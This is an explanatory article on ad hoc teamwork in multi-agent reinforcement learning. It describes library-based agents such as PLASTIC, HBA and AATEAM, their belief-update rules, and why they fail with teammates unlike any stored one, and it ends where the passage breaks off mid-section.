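# Why agents with a library of past teammates fail with new ones, and how transfer learning has been used to help

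## Cooperating with unfamiliar teammates: the problem and its terms

In artificial intelligence, ad hoc teamwork is the problem of cooperating towards a shared goal with teammates without having agreed or practised anything with them beforehand. *Teamwork with Limited Knowledge of Teammates* (Barrett, Stone and colleagues, 2013) describes a simple case. Several robots are working as a team to capture intruders when one of them breaks, and a new robot has to replace it at once without knowing the others' strategy. The others carry on as before because they weren't designed to adapt to a newcomer. The new robot cannot reprogram them or arrange to train with them, but it can watch how they move and adjust to them, and it may adjust faster if it has watched other teams in the past.

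Work on the problem goes back at least to 2005, when Bowling and McCracken studied a robot soccer player whose playbook differed from its teammates'. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) dates the field from their paper. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues stated the problem formally in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). They challenged other researchers to build an agent (a robot or program that senses its surroundings and acts on them) that could "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every team member can contribute. Researchers still use that definition, for instance in *Leave It Better Than Found* (2026).

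### What the definition assumes

The team members share a goal. Stone and colleagues had perfectly aligned interests in mind, while *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) also allows teammates some private objectives that do not conflict with the common task. The difference rarely matters in practice because, as *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) points out, the great majority of experiments give every agent the same reward.

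The teammates also cannot practice together beforehand, so nobody can assign roles in advance or train the whole team together. The designer controls only one member, called the ad hoc agent (some papers call it the ego agent or the learner).

Finally, the teammates are competent, in a precise but rather weak sense. Given a pool of possible teammates and a minimum acceptable score, a member of the pool is competent if some team from the pool that includes it can be expected to reach that score on the tasks in question. This doesn't guarantee that a competent teammate will succeed with the newcomer.

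Stone and colleagues proposed a scoring procedure to go with the definition. An evaluator draws a task at random and a team that can manage it, replaces one member with the ad hoc agent, and records the team's score. The evaluator repeats this many times and runs a rival agent through the same draws. The agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. An ad hoc agent may know the range of teammates it could meet, which can be as loose as an upper limit on their speed, but it does not know which of them it will get.

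Most experiments assume that the teammates do not learn, although the definition does not require this. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, the longest of the early studies, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2016) let teammates react to the ad hoc agent's immediate actions but kept their habits constant over time. This assumption makes the problem tractable, but it also makes the results weak evidence about partners who adapt in return, as people do.

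### States, policies and best responses

The field takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour leads to reward. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the position of every robot. An action is what an agent does in that state, and a reward is the number received as a result, here by the whole team. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards usually count slightly less than immediate ones.

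A teammate follows a policy too, and a teammate type is one complete way in which a teammate may behave. Write J(π, τ) for the reward that the team can expect when the ad hoc agent follows policy π and the teammate is of type τ. The best response to τ is then the policy that makes this number as large as possible:

BR(τ) = argmax over π of J(π, τ)

Different teammates can require very different best responses. In Overcooked, for example, a cooking game often used as a test task, two chefs share a kitchen. In the *VS-Bench* (2025) version, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and deliver it. The test teammates in *JaxAHT* (2026), a software toolkit for ad hoc teamwork, include one specialist in onions and another in plates, and each delivered dish earns the team 20 points. Suppose that each specialist does only its own job, and that the team has time to make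 ten soups if the chefs divide the work well but six if the ad hoc agent does every job itself. With these made-up numbers, the team scores as follows.

| Ad hoc agent's policy | Partner carries only onions | Partner carries only plates |
|---|---|---|
| Carry only plates | 200 | 0 |
| Carry only onions | 0 | 200 |
| Do every job | 120 | 120 |

The best response to the onion carrier is worthless with the plate carrier, and vice versa. If both partners are equally likely and the agent cannot tell them apart, it should do every job itself, which scores 120 points. If it knew which partner it had, it could score 80 more.

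In all but the smallest games, researchers can't compute best responses exactly, so they estimate them, typically by training a new agent with only one teammate. These estimates can be too low. In the *JaxAHT* experiments, agents that had trained with many different partners sometimes scored higher with a given teammate than the agent trained specifically for it. Researchers often report scores as a fraction of the estimated best response, so an estimate that is too low inflates the reported score.

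### Transfer between teammates

From the ad hoc agent's side, a teammate whose policy stays constant is simply part of the environment. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, express this as a formula. If the teammate can see the whole state, it reads:

P_τ(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) · τ(b | s)

The left-hand side is the probability that state s leads to state s′ when the ad hoc agent takes action a. This probability also depends on what the teammate does at the same moment, so the right-hand side sums over the teammate's possible actions b, weighting each by how likely type τ is to choose it. Replacing the teammate changes these probabilities, even if the kitchen or the pitch stays the same. A new teammate therefore amounts to a new task that is related to the old ones.

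Transfer learning reuses knowledge from one task or data set, called the source, to do better on another, called the target. Here the source is the agent's past teammates and the target is the new teammate, and only performance with the new teammate counts.

Transfer can also do harm. Negative transfer means doing worse with the transferred knowledge than without it, as when a chef who has only ever worked with onion carriers reaches for a plate out of habit. (Researchers have several measures of how much transfer helps.)

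### The test tasks

In pursuit, four predators chase one prey on a 20-by-20 grid. The grid wraps around, so a predator that leaves on one side comes back on the opposite side. At each step, all agents simultaneously move one square or stay put, and collisions are resolved at random. The prey moves at random, and the predators capture it by occupying all four neighbouring squares. It then reappears somewhere else. The score is the number of captures in 500 steps. The predators can all see one another but cannot exchange messages.

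Much of the value of the pursuit experiments comes from the teammates. Barrett and colleagues drew them from 41 predator teams that students had written for workshops on agent design. The students' assignment was to write teams that caught the prey quickly, and nobody mentioned ad hoc teamwork to them. The teams varied widely in approach and quality.

Results from pursuit also show that an agent can do better by playing the best response to mediocre teammates than by copying them. Barrett and colleagues used a 5 by 5 grid, small enough to calculate the best response to a known teammate exactly. With "greedy" predators, which head for the nearest free square beside the prey and ignore the other predators, the best response led to 92.82 captures on average, compared with 67.77 for an agent that copied the greedy behaviour. With "teammate-aware" predators, which leave the closest square to whichever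 predator is farthest from the prey, the figures were 81.04 and 63.88.

Half field offense is a simulated robot soccer task in which attackers on one half of the pitch try to score against defenders and a goalkeeper. The small version is two against two, and the full version is four against five. The attack fails if the ball leaves that half, if the defence wins the ball, or if 50 seconds pass without a goal. The score is the fraction of attacks that end in a goal. The teammates in *Making Friends on the Fly* came from seven existing RoboCup teams, most of them leading entrants in the 2013 competition.

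More recent work mostly uses other games:

- Overcooked, the soup game, comes in several kitchen layouts, some of which force the chefs to divide the work, and both chefs can see everything.
- OvercookedV2, by Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), limits how far each chef can see, can hide the current recipe from one of them, and adds randomness.
- Level-Based Foraging, which Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction*, list among their open-source environments, has agents collect food on a grid, where an item can require several agents to load it together.
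- Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and may give only restricted hints, with a maximum score of 25.

### Recognising, coping and learning

Papers use "unknown teammate" for quite different situations, and three questions are easy to confuse: whether the agent can recognise a teammate it already knows, whether it can play well immediately with one it has never met, and whether it can learn to play better with that new teammate over time.

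The half field offense experiments in *Making Friends on the Fly* test whether an agent can recognize a team it has played with before. The agent had 100,000 episodes of experience with each of seven teams and a separate policy for each. It then joined one of the seven without knowing which. After five episodes, the right policy ranked first about 90% of the time. Barrett and colleagues call these teammates unknown, although the agent had already played with all of them.

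Testing whether an agent can play well immediately with a stranger requires a held-out teammate, one whose type the experimenters kept out of the agent's memory and training. The pursuit experiments left out one student team at a time. Even a held-out teammate may resemble the ones the agent knows. Barrett and colleagues measured how well the agent's stored knowledge predicted its teammates' actions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than treating all actions as equally likely. The score was 0.301 with models of all 29 teams from one student group, including the current team, and 0.280 with the current team left out. Models of the other teams predicted the missing one almost as well, so this was a fairly mild test of coping with unfamiliar teammates.

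A neighbouring field, zero-shot coordination, focuses on performing well from the first moment. Its boundary with ad hoc teamwork is not settled. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents have identical rewards, while *Leave It Better Than Found* defines the difference by when strategies are chosen: in zero-shot coordination, players must fix them before they meet and cannot adapt during play.

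The usual test in that field is to train several agents separately, each with a copy of itself, and then pair them with one another. When Gessler and colleagues did this with ten agents in an Overcooked kitchen called Counter Circuit, the average score fell from 163 with the agents' own copies to 59 with unfamiliar partners. The researchers then trained the agents again, still only with their own copies, but started the training games from situations that had come up between mismatched pairs. The score with unfamiliar partners rose to 140, which suggests that much of the original drop came from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing habits.

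Much of the original failure therefore came from agents reaching situations they had never seen, rather than from disagreement about how to cooperate. I would not extend this to every kitchen, because in Coordination Ring a gap of 71 points out of 118 remained. The same extra training helped much less in OvercookedV2. In one layout where the chefs must work out a signalling system during play, agents with that training scored 161 with copies of themselves and −55 with unfamiliar teammates.

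That layout requires learning during play. The evidence of such learning is a score that improves over successive games with the same held-out teammate. Jing and colleagues keep the teammate's policy fixed, so the teammate's adaptation cannot explain an improvement. An agent can play decently with a stranger in the first game and still fail this test if it plays no better in the fiftieth. But a rising score does not prove learning. The soccer agent's results also improved over its first games, when it was only finding the right one of seven policies it already had.

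### The library

Stone and colleagues suggested thinking of an ad hoc agent as having a toolbox, with a tool for each class of teammate and a method for telling the classes apart. In later versions, such as the PLASTIC algorithm of *Making Friends on the Fly*, the toolbox is a library of models of past teammates or policies for playing with them. While it plays, the agent maintains a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the library's entries that sum to one. It shifts the belief towards the entries that best predict what the current teammate does, and chooses its actions based on this belief. How well this works with an unfamiliar teammate depends on coverage, meaning how well the past teammates represent the responses that future ones will require.

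## How a library-based agent recognises and responds to a teammate

The best-known library-based agent is PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation), which Barrett and colleagues tested on pursuit and half field offense. Before joining a team, the agent learns about each past teammate and stores the result as an entry in its library. After joining, it chooses an action according to its belief about which entry fits the current team, then updates that belief based on what the team does. It repeats this until the task is over. The designer can add hand-written entries to the learned ones, or give the agent an initial belief about which entries are more common. In the experiments, every entry started out equally likely.

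The algorithm comes in two versions. PLASTIC-Model stores predictions of what teammates will do and works out its own best action during play. PLASTIC-Policy stores a finished policy for playing with each past team and only has to pick one. Barrett and colleagues used PLASTIC-Model for pursuit and PLASTIC-Policy for soccer.

### Learning about past teammates

PLASTIC-Model learns to predict the actions of past teammates. In pursuit, the agent watched each past team for 50,000 steps and recorded every situation and the move each predator made in it. From these records it built a decision tree, a series of questions about the situation that ends in a probability for each of the five possible moves. The questions cover where the prey and the other predators are, whether the predator is next to the prey, and which squares around the prey are occupied. They also cover the predator's last two moves,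 since a predator that has been heading left will probably keep heading left. Barrett and colleagues tried several other learning methods, but decision trees gave the best combination of accuracy and training time.

The tree predicts only what teammates will do. The agent already knows the rules of the grid, so it can combine them with the tree's predictions to calculate how likely each of its possible moves is to lead to any new situation.

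This doesn't carry over well to soccer. Positions are continuous, kicks and runs are noisy, and the agent can see where its teammates ended up but not what they decided to do. A planner with a slightly wrong model of the game may also settle on actions that work only in the model. PLASTIC-Policy therefore learns directly from play. The agent played 100,000 episodes with each past team, trying out different actions, and stored each experience as the state, its own action, the reward and the next state. With the ball, it could shoot, pass to a particular teammate, or dribble in one of two ways. Without the ball, it had seven options, such as moving towards the ball or away from the nearest opponent. It earned 1,000 points for a goal, lost 1,000 for a failed attack, and lost 1 for every time step.

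The agent uses these experiences twice. It first learns a policy from them with a method called fitted Q iteration. Q(s, a) is an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. All the estimates start at zero, and the agent repeatedly recalculates them from its stored experiences:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Each round of recalculation spreads the value of a goal backwards, from the shot to the pass before it and so on. The finished policy takes the action with the highest Q. The formula has no term for the teammates, but their behaviour determines which next states follow, so the policy is an approximate best response to that one team.

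The agent also keeps the experiences as a record of how the team moves. The policy alone can't identify a team because it specifies only the agent's own actions.

### Updating the belief

The standard way to update a belief is Bayes' rule. The agent multiplies each entry's old probability by the probability that entry assigned to the observed action, then rescales the results so they sum to one. This works well if one entry is exactly right, but it is risky if all of them are approximations, because an entry that assigns zero probability to a single observed action drops to zero and can never recover. A tree that correctly predicts 99 of a teammate's 100 actions could be eliminated by the one it gets wrong.

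Barrett and colleagues use a gentler rule in both versions of PLASTIC:

loss = 1 − P(observed action | entry)

new weight ∝ (1 − η × loss) × old weight

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and the agent again rescales the weights to sum to one. The number η (eta) sets the speed of learning. It is at most 0.5, and was 0.1 in the soccer tests.

Suppose two entries each have a probability of 0.5, and the teammate takes an action to which entry A gave a probability of 1 and entry B a probability of 0. A has a loss of 0 and keeps its weight of 0.5. B has a loss of 1, so the agent multiplies its weight by 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.9, which leaves 0.45. After rescaling, A has a probability of about 0.53 and B about 0.47, whereas Bayes' rule would have given 1 and 0.

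The gentler rule is slower than Bayes' rule to favour one entry over another. With η = 0.1, a single observation can't change the odds between two entries by more than a factor of about 1.11, so getting from even odds to ten to one takes 22 observations in a row that flatly contradict one entry and fully match the other. Weaker evidence takes longer. If one entry gives each observed action a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.2, Bayes' rule passes ten to one after three observations, and the gentler rule needs 55. Barrett and colleagues accepted the slower updates because an ad hoc agent usually won't have an exact model of its teammate, and their informal tests supported this choice. They took the rule from research on regret minimisation, where it performs close to the best possible even if an adversary picks the examples.

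They also state that the rule is guaranteed to converge to the true model if the library contains it. That is right for teammates that always do the same thing in the same situation, but it can fail for teammates that act partly at random. For example, a teammate might go left 60% of the time and right 40%, while the library holds the correct entry and one that predicts "left" with certainty. After six moves left and four right, the correct entry keeps 0.96⁶ × 0.94⁴ ≈ 0.61 of its weight. The overconfident entry loses weight only on the four moves right, so it keeps more, 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66, and its lead grows the longer the agent watches. Bayes' rule would have eliminated the overconfident entry at the first move right.

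How much this matters depends on whether the two entries call for different responses. It did little visible harm in pursuit, where Barrett and colleagues gave the agent models of four hand-written behaviours, two of them random, and let it work out which one its teammates were following. It did only slightly worse than an agent that knew the answer from the start.

PLASTIC-Policy estimates the probability in the formula from its records, because it has no decision trees to supply it. Neves and Sardinha (2022), in *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates*, write this estimate as P(s′ | m, s), the probability that the team recorded in m would have moved the game from state s to state s′. For each past team, the agent finds the stored state most similar to s and compares the state that followed it with s′, feature by feature. It treats any difference as random noise with a bell-shaped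 distribution and a standard deviation of 4 units for distances and 40 degrees for angles. A player 4 units from where the record predicts therefore gets about 61% of the score of a perfect match, and one 8 units away gets about 14%. The agent then multiplies the scores for all the features.

This nearest-neighbour method depends on how similarity between states is measured. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that two states can be close by this measure but require quite different behaviour, in which case the estimate is wrong. The gentle update can tolerate a few such errors, but not frequent ones.

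### Choosing an action

PLASTIC-Model plans by simulation, with an algorithm called UCT (Upper Confidence bounds for Trees) that had already worked well in the board game Go. Starting from the current state, the agent plays out many possible futures in its head. In each playout it tries a sequence of its own moves, while the stored models supply the teammates' moves and the rules of the grid settle what happens. Afterwards it adjusts its estimates of how good the moves were. Within a playout, it picks the move with the highest value of

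Q(s, a) + c · √( ln n(s) / n(s, a) )

where n(s) is the number of times that it has simulated state s, n(s, a) is the number of times that it chose move a there, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have gone well so far. The second is large for moves that the agent has rarely tried, which keeps it from dismissing a good move after one unlucky playout. When the simulations are finished, it makes the move with the highest Q.

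At the start of each playout, the agent draws one model from its library at random, according to the current probabilities. A model with a probability of 0.7 therefore simulates the teammates in about 70% of the playouts. The agent keeps the same model until the playout ends, because switching partway could lead to situations that no single model would produce. It pools the results from all the playouts, so its estimates are averages over the models, weighted by their probabilities.

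Planning with UCT performs almost as well as an exact calculation. On the 5-by-5 grid, finding the true best response to greedy predators took about 12 hours on a computing cluster. UCT took less than ten seconds for a whole episode and averaged only about one capture fewer. On the 20-by-20 grid, which has about 10¹³ states, the exact calculation is infeasible, but UCT still did far better than copying the teammates when the agent had the correct model of them. With predators that sometimes take a longer route to the prey, UCT averaged 15.07 captures and copying averaged 6.12. With predators that pick a new destination near the prey at every step, UCT averaged 14.47 and copying 2.60.

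PLASTIC-Policy chooses actions much more simply. At each step, it follows only the policy of the most probable entry in its library.

The soup example from the previous section shows how this can lose points. Suppose the ad hoc chef believes with probability p that its partner carries only onions, and otherwise that it carries only plates. Carrying only plates earns 200p points on average, and doing every job earns 120 either way. An agent that averages over its belief will do every job when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, carry only plates when p is higher, and carry only onions when p is lower. An agent with one stored policy for each partner will carry only plates even when p is 0.51, and if it is wrong it scores nothing until its belief changes. Adding the do-every-job policy to the library wouldn't fix this, because the agent picks the entry that best matches the teammate and doesn't compare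 how many points the policies would earn.

PLASTIC-Model also copes better with mixed teams, because it needs one model per type of teammate, whereas PLASTIC-Policy needs one policy per team. If three teammates can be any mixture of seven types, PLASTIC-Model needs 7 models and PLASTIC-Policy needs 84 policies. This problem didn't arise in the experiments, because one developer had written all the teammates on any given team. If a model changes, the planner can use the new one, while PLASTIC-Policy has to learn the policy again. The advantage of PLASTIC-Policy is that it works in games too complicated to simulate accurately.

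### The half field offense tests

The soccer experiments used the same seven RoboCup teams for training and testing. In each of 1,000 trials, the agent joined one team at random for a series of episodes, and Barrett and colleagues measured how often the team scored.

*Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015), which introduced PLASTIC-Policy, compared it with several other agents. One was told which team it had joined and used the correct policy from the start. Another used a single policy trained on the combined data from all seven teams, without trying to tell them apart. A third, a bandit, used one of the seven policies for a whole episode, recorded whether the team scored, and gradually chose the policies with the best results more often. The paper also measured how well the teams did when they played one attacker short.

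| Fraction of attacks that ended in a goal | Two attackers | Four attackers |
|---|---|---|
| No ad hoc agent, one attacker short | 0.190 | 0.290 |
| Bandit after 100 episodes | 0.377 | 0.341 |
| One policy trained with all seven teams | 0.382 | 0.350 |
| Bandit after long learning | 0.418 (about 10,000 episodes) | 0.357 (about 20,000 episodes) |

Within the 25 episodes that Barrett and colleagues plotted, PLASTIC-Policy came to match the agent that knew its team. It beat both the bandit and the single policy throughout in the two-attacker game, and from the third episode on in the four-attacker game.

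The bandit was slow because each goal or miss provides little information. An agent needs roughly 1,200 attacks with each policy to distinguish one that scores in 42% of attacks from one that scores in 38%, if the difference must be twice its standard error. Seven policies would require 8,400 attacks, which is about as many as the bandit took. The bandit also learns only about the policy it is playing. PLASTIC-Policy learns from how its teammates move, and each movement is evidence about all seven entries, whichever policy the agent is following. It can therefore always play the policy it currently rates best without getting stuck on a wrong one.

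The correct entry ranked first 90% of the time after five episodes, but its probability took more than 15 episodes to pass 90%. This uncertainty did no harm because PLASTIC-Policy uses only the top-ranked entry.

Most of the benefit came from having another competent attacker on the pitch, and recognising the team added much less. In the two-attacker game, adding an agent with a single all-purpose policy doubled the scoring rate from 0.190 to 0.382. Choosing the right policy for the team, judged by the bandit's eventual score, added about four more goals per hundred attacks. In the four-attacker game, it added less than one. These last two figures are probably a little low, because the bandit may not have found the best policy every time.

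The soccer results are good evidence that an agent can quickly recognise a complicated team from the way it moves. The correct policy was always among the seven, so the results don't show how well the agent handles new teams, which Barrett and colleagues tested only in the pursuit task.

### A version from game theory

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, arrived at much the same design from another direction. They start from the Bayesian games of John Harsanyi, in which every player has a private type that the others can't see, and add states and time. Their agent, Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination or HBA, doesn't know which types exist. The designer therefore supplies a set of guesses, and these serve as the library. With one teammate, HBA chooses the action a with the highest value of

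E(a) = Σ_θ Pr(θ | H) · Σ_b π_θ(b | H) · Q(a, b)

H is everything that has happened so far, and Pr(θ | H) is the agent's belief that its teammate is of type θ. π_θ(b | H) is the probability that a teammate of that type takes action b next. Q(a, b) is the payoff when the agent takes action a and the teammate takes action b, including the expected future payoff. The agent averages this payoff over the types its teammate might be and the actions it might take, as PLASTIC-Model does by sampling. A type can depend on the whole history, so it can also describe a teammate that learns, but PLASTIC's experiments did not include such teammates.

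Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had the same problem with zero probabilities. They also had to allow for teammates that change type, since an entry that is wrong now may be right later. They therefore added up the probabilities that an entry gave to the observed actions, instead of multiplying them as Bayes' rule does, and gave recent actions more weight. With their settings, actions older than about ten steps had no effect. They tested this in Level-Based Foraging with a partner that switched among four known types every 10 to 20 steps. The agent did as well as one that always knew the current type, and significantly better than one that used the ordinary Bayes' rule. However, adding up probabilities favours overconfident entries, as PLASTIC's rule does. HBA's theoretical guarantees also depend on what the designer put into the library.

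At a science exhibition in 2012, 241 visitors played 20 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors against HBA or a rival algorithm. HBA had only a handful of simple guesses about how people play, but it won significantly more often than either the visitors or the rival. This suggests that even a small, crude library can help an agent pick up human habits, although Rock-Paper-Scissors does not involve teamwork.

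### Blending the entries

PLASTIC-Policy's main weakness, according to *AATEAM* (Chen, Andrejczuk and colleagues, 2020), is that it follows only one library entry at a time. If a teammate's behaviour falls between two entries, neither policy is quite right, and switching between them takes time that a soccer player may not have. The AATEAM agent instead combines the outputs of all its entries at every decision.

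Each entry in AATEAM is a neural network for one past teammate type. Chen and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a policy for playing with that teammate. They then ran the policy for 200,000 episodes and kept the successful ones as training examples. The network learned to imitate the policy's choices from the sequence of states so far, using an attention mechanism to weight each earlier state's influence on the current decision. It also learned to predict an internal encoding of the current game state from the earlier states and actions. If the prediction is close, the current teammate is probably behaving like the one the network was trained on.

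The distance between prediction and reality determines how much say each network gets:

weight of network j = exp(−10 · dist_j) / Σ_k exp(−10 · dist_k)

Suppose two networks have distances of 0.1 and 0.2, which give them weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the first gives shooting a probability of 0.5 and passing 0.4, and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.8, the weighted averages are 0.39 for shooting and 0.51 for passing. AATEAM therefore passes the ball, whereas PLASTIC-Policy would have followed the closer match and taken the shot.

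AATEAM's blending does not amount to planning under uncertainty, because the numbers it averages measure how readily each stored policy would take an action, not how bad a mistake would be. Each network also starts every episode with a blank memory, so AATEAM cannot use what it observed of a teammate in earlier episodes.

Chen and colleagues compared the two agents in two-against-two soccer, with five teammates that both agents had trained with and five that neither had met. Each agent played 10,000 episodes with each teammate. AATEAM generally scored more often with both known and new teammates, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one teammate in each group. With some known teammates it beat the policy trained specifically for them, which suggests that those policies were noticeably worse than best responses.

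Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the time limit of 100 milliseconds per decision. PLASTIC-Policy may not finish searching its records for the closest match in that time, which could make it jump between policies. This is plausible, but they didn't report how often it happened. The simulator also gave no signal of which other player had the ball, so their version of PLASTIC-Policy could record how the team moved only from moments when the ad hoc agent itself could kick it. That left PLASTIC-Policy with rather little evidence. The experiment shows that AATEAM is a good agent, but it doesn't show whether blending is better than choosing.

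Researchers have continued to build both kinds. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes two later agents, TSF and MESH, that score each strategy in a library by how well it explains the partner's recent actions. TSF selects one strategy from a library of hand-written and trained agents. MESH takes a weighted combination of strategies learned from grouped recordings of people playing together. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* calls belief updating over a fixed set of types the traditional approach and notes that more recent work often uses a neural network to summarise the teammate's behaviour instead. Researchers still use PLASTIC as a benchmark, for instance in *CooT* (2025), where it represents library methods in general.

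### Recognising a team from a partial view

PLASTIC and AATEAM both need to observe the whole state of the game, but a robot with a camera sees only what is near it, and the best clue to its teammates' strategy may be out of view. Earlier attempts to deal with this had other drawbacks. ATPO, for example, could identify teams from partial observations alone, but human experts had to write out a complete table of probabilities for every team and task. This limited it to environments with fewer than 5,000 states, and calculating a single best response could take 12 hours.

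*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) replaced those tables with a trained classifier. The agent plays with each known team and learns a policy for it, as in PLASTIC-Policy, and saves the sequences of its actions and observations, labelled with the team and task. A recurrent neural network, which has a memory of earlier inputs, then learns to predict the label from the sequence. During play, the network produces new probabilities after every observation, and the agent mixes its stored policies in those proportions. Because the network learns from examples how to update the probabilities, the agent doesn't need a formula for doing so.

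Ribeiro and colleagues tested the agent in pursuit and Level-Based Foraging, on grids of up to 10 by 10 squares with almost a million states. The agent could see only the 5-by-5 area around itself. They report that it identified the teams and tasks effectively and helped to complete the tasks, although each experiment had only 16 trials. Every team followed one of three strategies that the agent had already encountered. The researchers explicitly exclude entirely new teams, and the agent's design cannot represent them, because the probabilities of the known teams always add up to one, however little the current team resembles any of them.

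## Why the method fails when no stored teammate resembles the new one

Like RecBayes, PLASTIC cannot represent a teammate that fits none of the entries in its library, so it acts as if one of them fits.

### The belief only compares entries

Suppose that a library has three entries and that a new teammate is unlike all of them. Entry A gives the teammate's actual actions a probability of 0.5 on average, entry B 0.4 and entry C 0.2. With PLASTIC's update rule and η = 0.1, a typical observation multiplies A's weight by 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, B's by 0.94 and C's by 0.92. If the entries started out equal, the belief in A after 200 observations is

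0.95²⁰⁰ / (0.95²⁰⁰ + 0.94²⁰⁰ + 0.92²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.89

The agent now assigns 89% probability to an entry that predicts only half of what its teammate does. That probability would barely change if all three entries fitted the teammate much better or much worse, as long as the gaps between them stayed the same.

| Average probability that the three entries give to the teammate's actions | Belief in the best entry after 200 observations |
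|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 | 88% |
| 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 | 89% |
| 0.3, 0.2 and 0 | 90% |

A high belief in an entry is therefore very weak evidence that the entry fits well, because the belief depends heavily on what else is in the library. If the designer added a fourth entry with an average of 0.9 to the original three, the belief in A after the same 200 observations would be less than 0.1%.

Ordinary Bayes' rule has the same problem and leads to a firm conclusion sooner. If A, B and C gave every action exactly the probabilities above, the belief in A would be about 99% after 20 observations. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) write in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that beliefs of this kind "are no measure of truth". A high belief in one type means only that the other types explained the observations less well.

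Bayes' rule sometimes breaks down visibly. If every entry has given a probability of zero to something the teammate did, all the weights are zero and the agent cannot rescale them. This can happen even when the library contains the right types, if the teammate switches between one that always takes action A and one that always takes action B. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) point out in *E-HBA* that, in the worst case, the HBA agent then plays at random, though a designer could at least notice such bad play. PLASTIC's gentler rule never reduces all the weights to zero, because with η = 0.1 a single observation removes at most a tenth of an entry's weight, so the agent continues with a belief that looks normal.

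Adding an entry for "none of these" is difficult because it must also give probabilities to the teammate's actions, so that the agent can compare it with the other entries. In pursuit, where a predator has five possible moves, the obvious choice is to give each move a probability of 0.2. This entry would score exactly as well as C does in the example, so it would also score lower than A. The agent needs a way to judge A by itself, which tests of absolute fit are meant to provide.

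### A good prediction can come with the wrong response

A library entry can predict most of a teammate's actions and still be a poor guide to cooperating with it. In a kitchen where the teammate cooks and the ad hoc agent delivers, for example, the teammate might make nine decisions about fetching ingredients for each soup, then turn left and put the soup on the left-hand counter. The agent earns the points only if it is waiting at that counter, so an entry that predicts all nine fetching decisions but not the left turn could send it to the wrong place.

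Entry A predicts all nine fetching decisions correctly, but wrongly predicts that the teammate will turn right at the end. Entry B predicts a different order for fetching the ingredients and gets four of the nine decisions wrong, but it predicts the correct counter. An agent responding to A waits on the right and earns nothing, while one responding to B waits on the left, which works every time because the order of the ingredients makes no difference to the agent.

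The update rule nevertheless favours A, because it counts every action equally although the reward depends on just one of them. If both entries make their predictions with certainty, each soup multiplies A's weight by 0.9 for its one mistake and B's by 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 for its four. Starting from even odds, the belief in A is about 83% after five soups and 96% after ten. A is already ahead when the first soup is ready, so the agent goes to the wrong counter from the beginning and becomes more confident in A with every soup it fails to deliver.

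Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy give an even smaller example in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*. A teammate alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent's task is to choose the same direction as the teammate once. The library has two wrong entries, one that always goes right and one that repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each correctly predicts only about half of the teammate's moves, but the agent finishes the task by the second move because both entries correctly predict "right" there. If the library instead has a single entry that alternates but starts with right, the agent chooses the wrong direction every time, always expecting to succeed. With PLASTIC's rule, the agent would keep failing forever, because its belief in a lone entry is 1 however badly that entry predicts.

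An agent can do well with a new teammate who doesn't resemble any stored one, as long as its library has an entry whose response works with that teammate and its belief leads it to that entry. For example, the agent should respond the same way to two chefs who take different routes to the same counter, so its library needs only one of them.

### Planning with a wrong model

PLASTIC-Model plans its responses instead of retrieving stored ones, so it can do things that no past teammate required. However, the quality of its plans depends on its models of teammates. As the agent simulates more playouts, its choices approach the best response to the simulated teammates, who may be quite different from the real ones, and the extra computation does not correct that difference.

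Barrett and colleagues state that with imperfect teammate models the error of the resulting policy is unbounded, and that this is equally true of exact planning methods. Taken literally this is a little too strong, since an agent cannot lose more than the highest possible score. There is also a limit on the loss if the model is nearly right everywhere. Suppose that a task lasts T steps and the total reward lies between 0 and R. Suppose also that in every situation, the chance that the real teammates depart from the simulated ones is at most ε. The chance that they do so at any point in the task is then at most Tε, so the agent misjudges the value of any plan by at most TεR. It might overrate the plan it chooses by that amount and underrate the best plan by the same amount, which gives

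loss ≤ 2 · T · ε · R

In pursuit, T is 500, so even if the models were wrong only once in a thousand steps, the limit would be R, the entire score. For practical purposes, Barrett and colleagues are right, and an agent that plans with approximate models has no useful guarantee.

The condition "in every situation" is also hard to meet. In pursuit, the agent learned its decision trees by watching complete teams whose members all came from the same student. It then replaces one of those members and behaves differently, which can take the team into situations that are rare or absent in the records, where the trees may be least reliable. The planning algorithm does not steer the agent away from such situations, and the agent will seek them out if its model overestimates how well they will turn out.

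### Selecting is limited by what the library contains

PLASTIC-Policy doesn't plan, so it has a different limitation. Write π for the policy it has settled on and π* for the stored policy that would score highest with the new teammate τ. The points it misses compared with the best response split into two parts:

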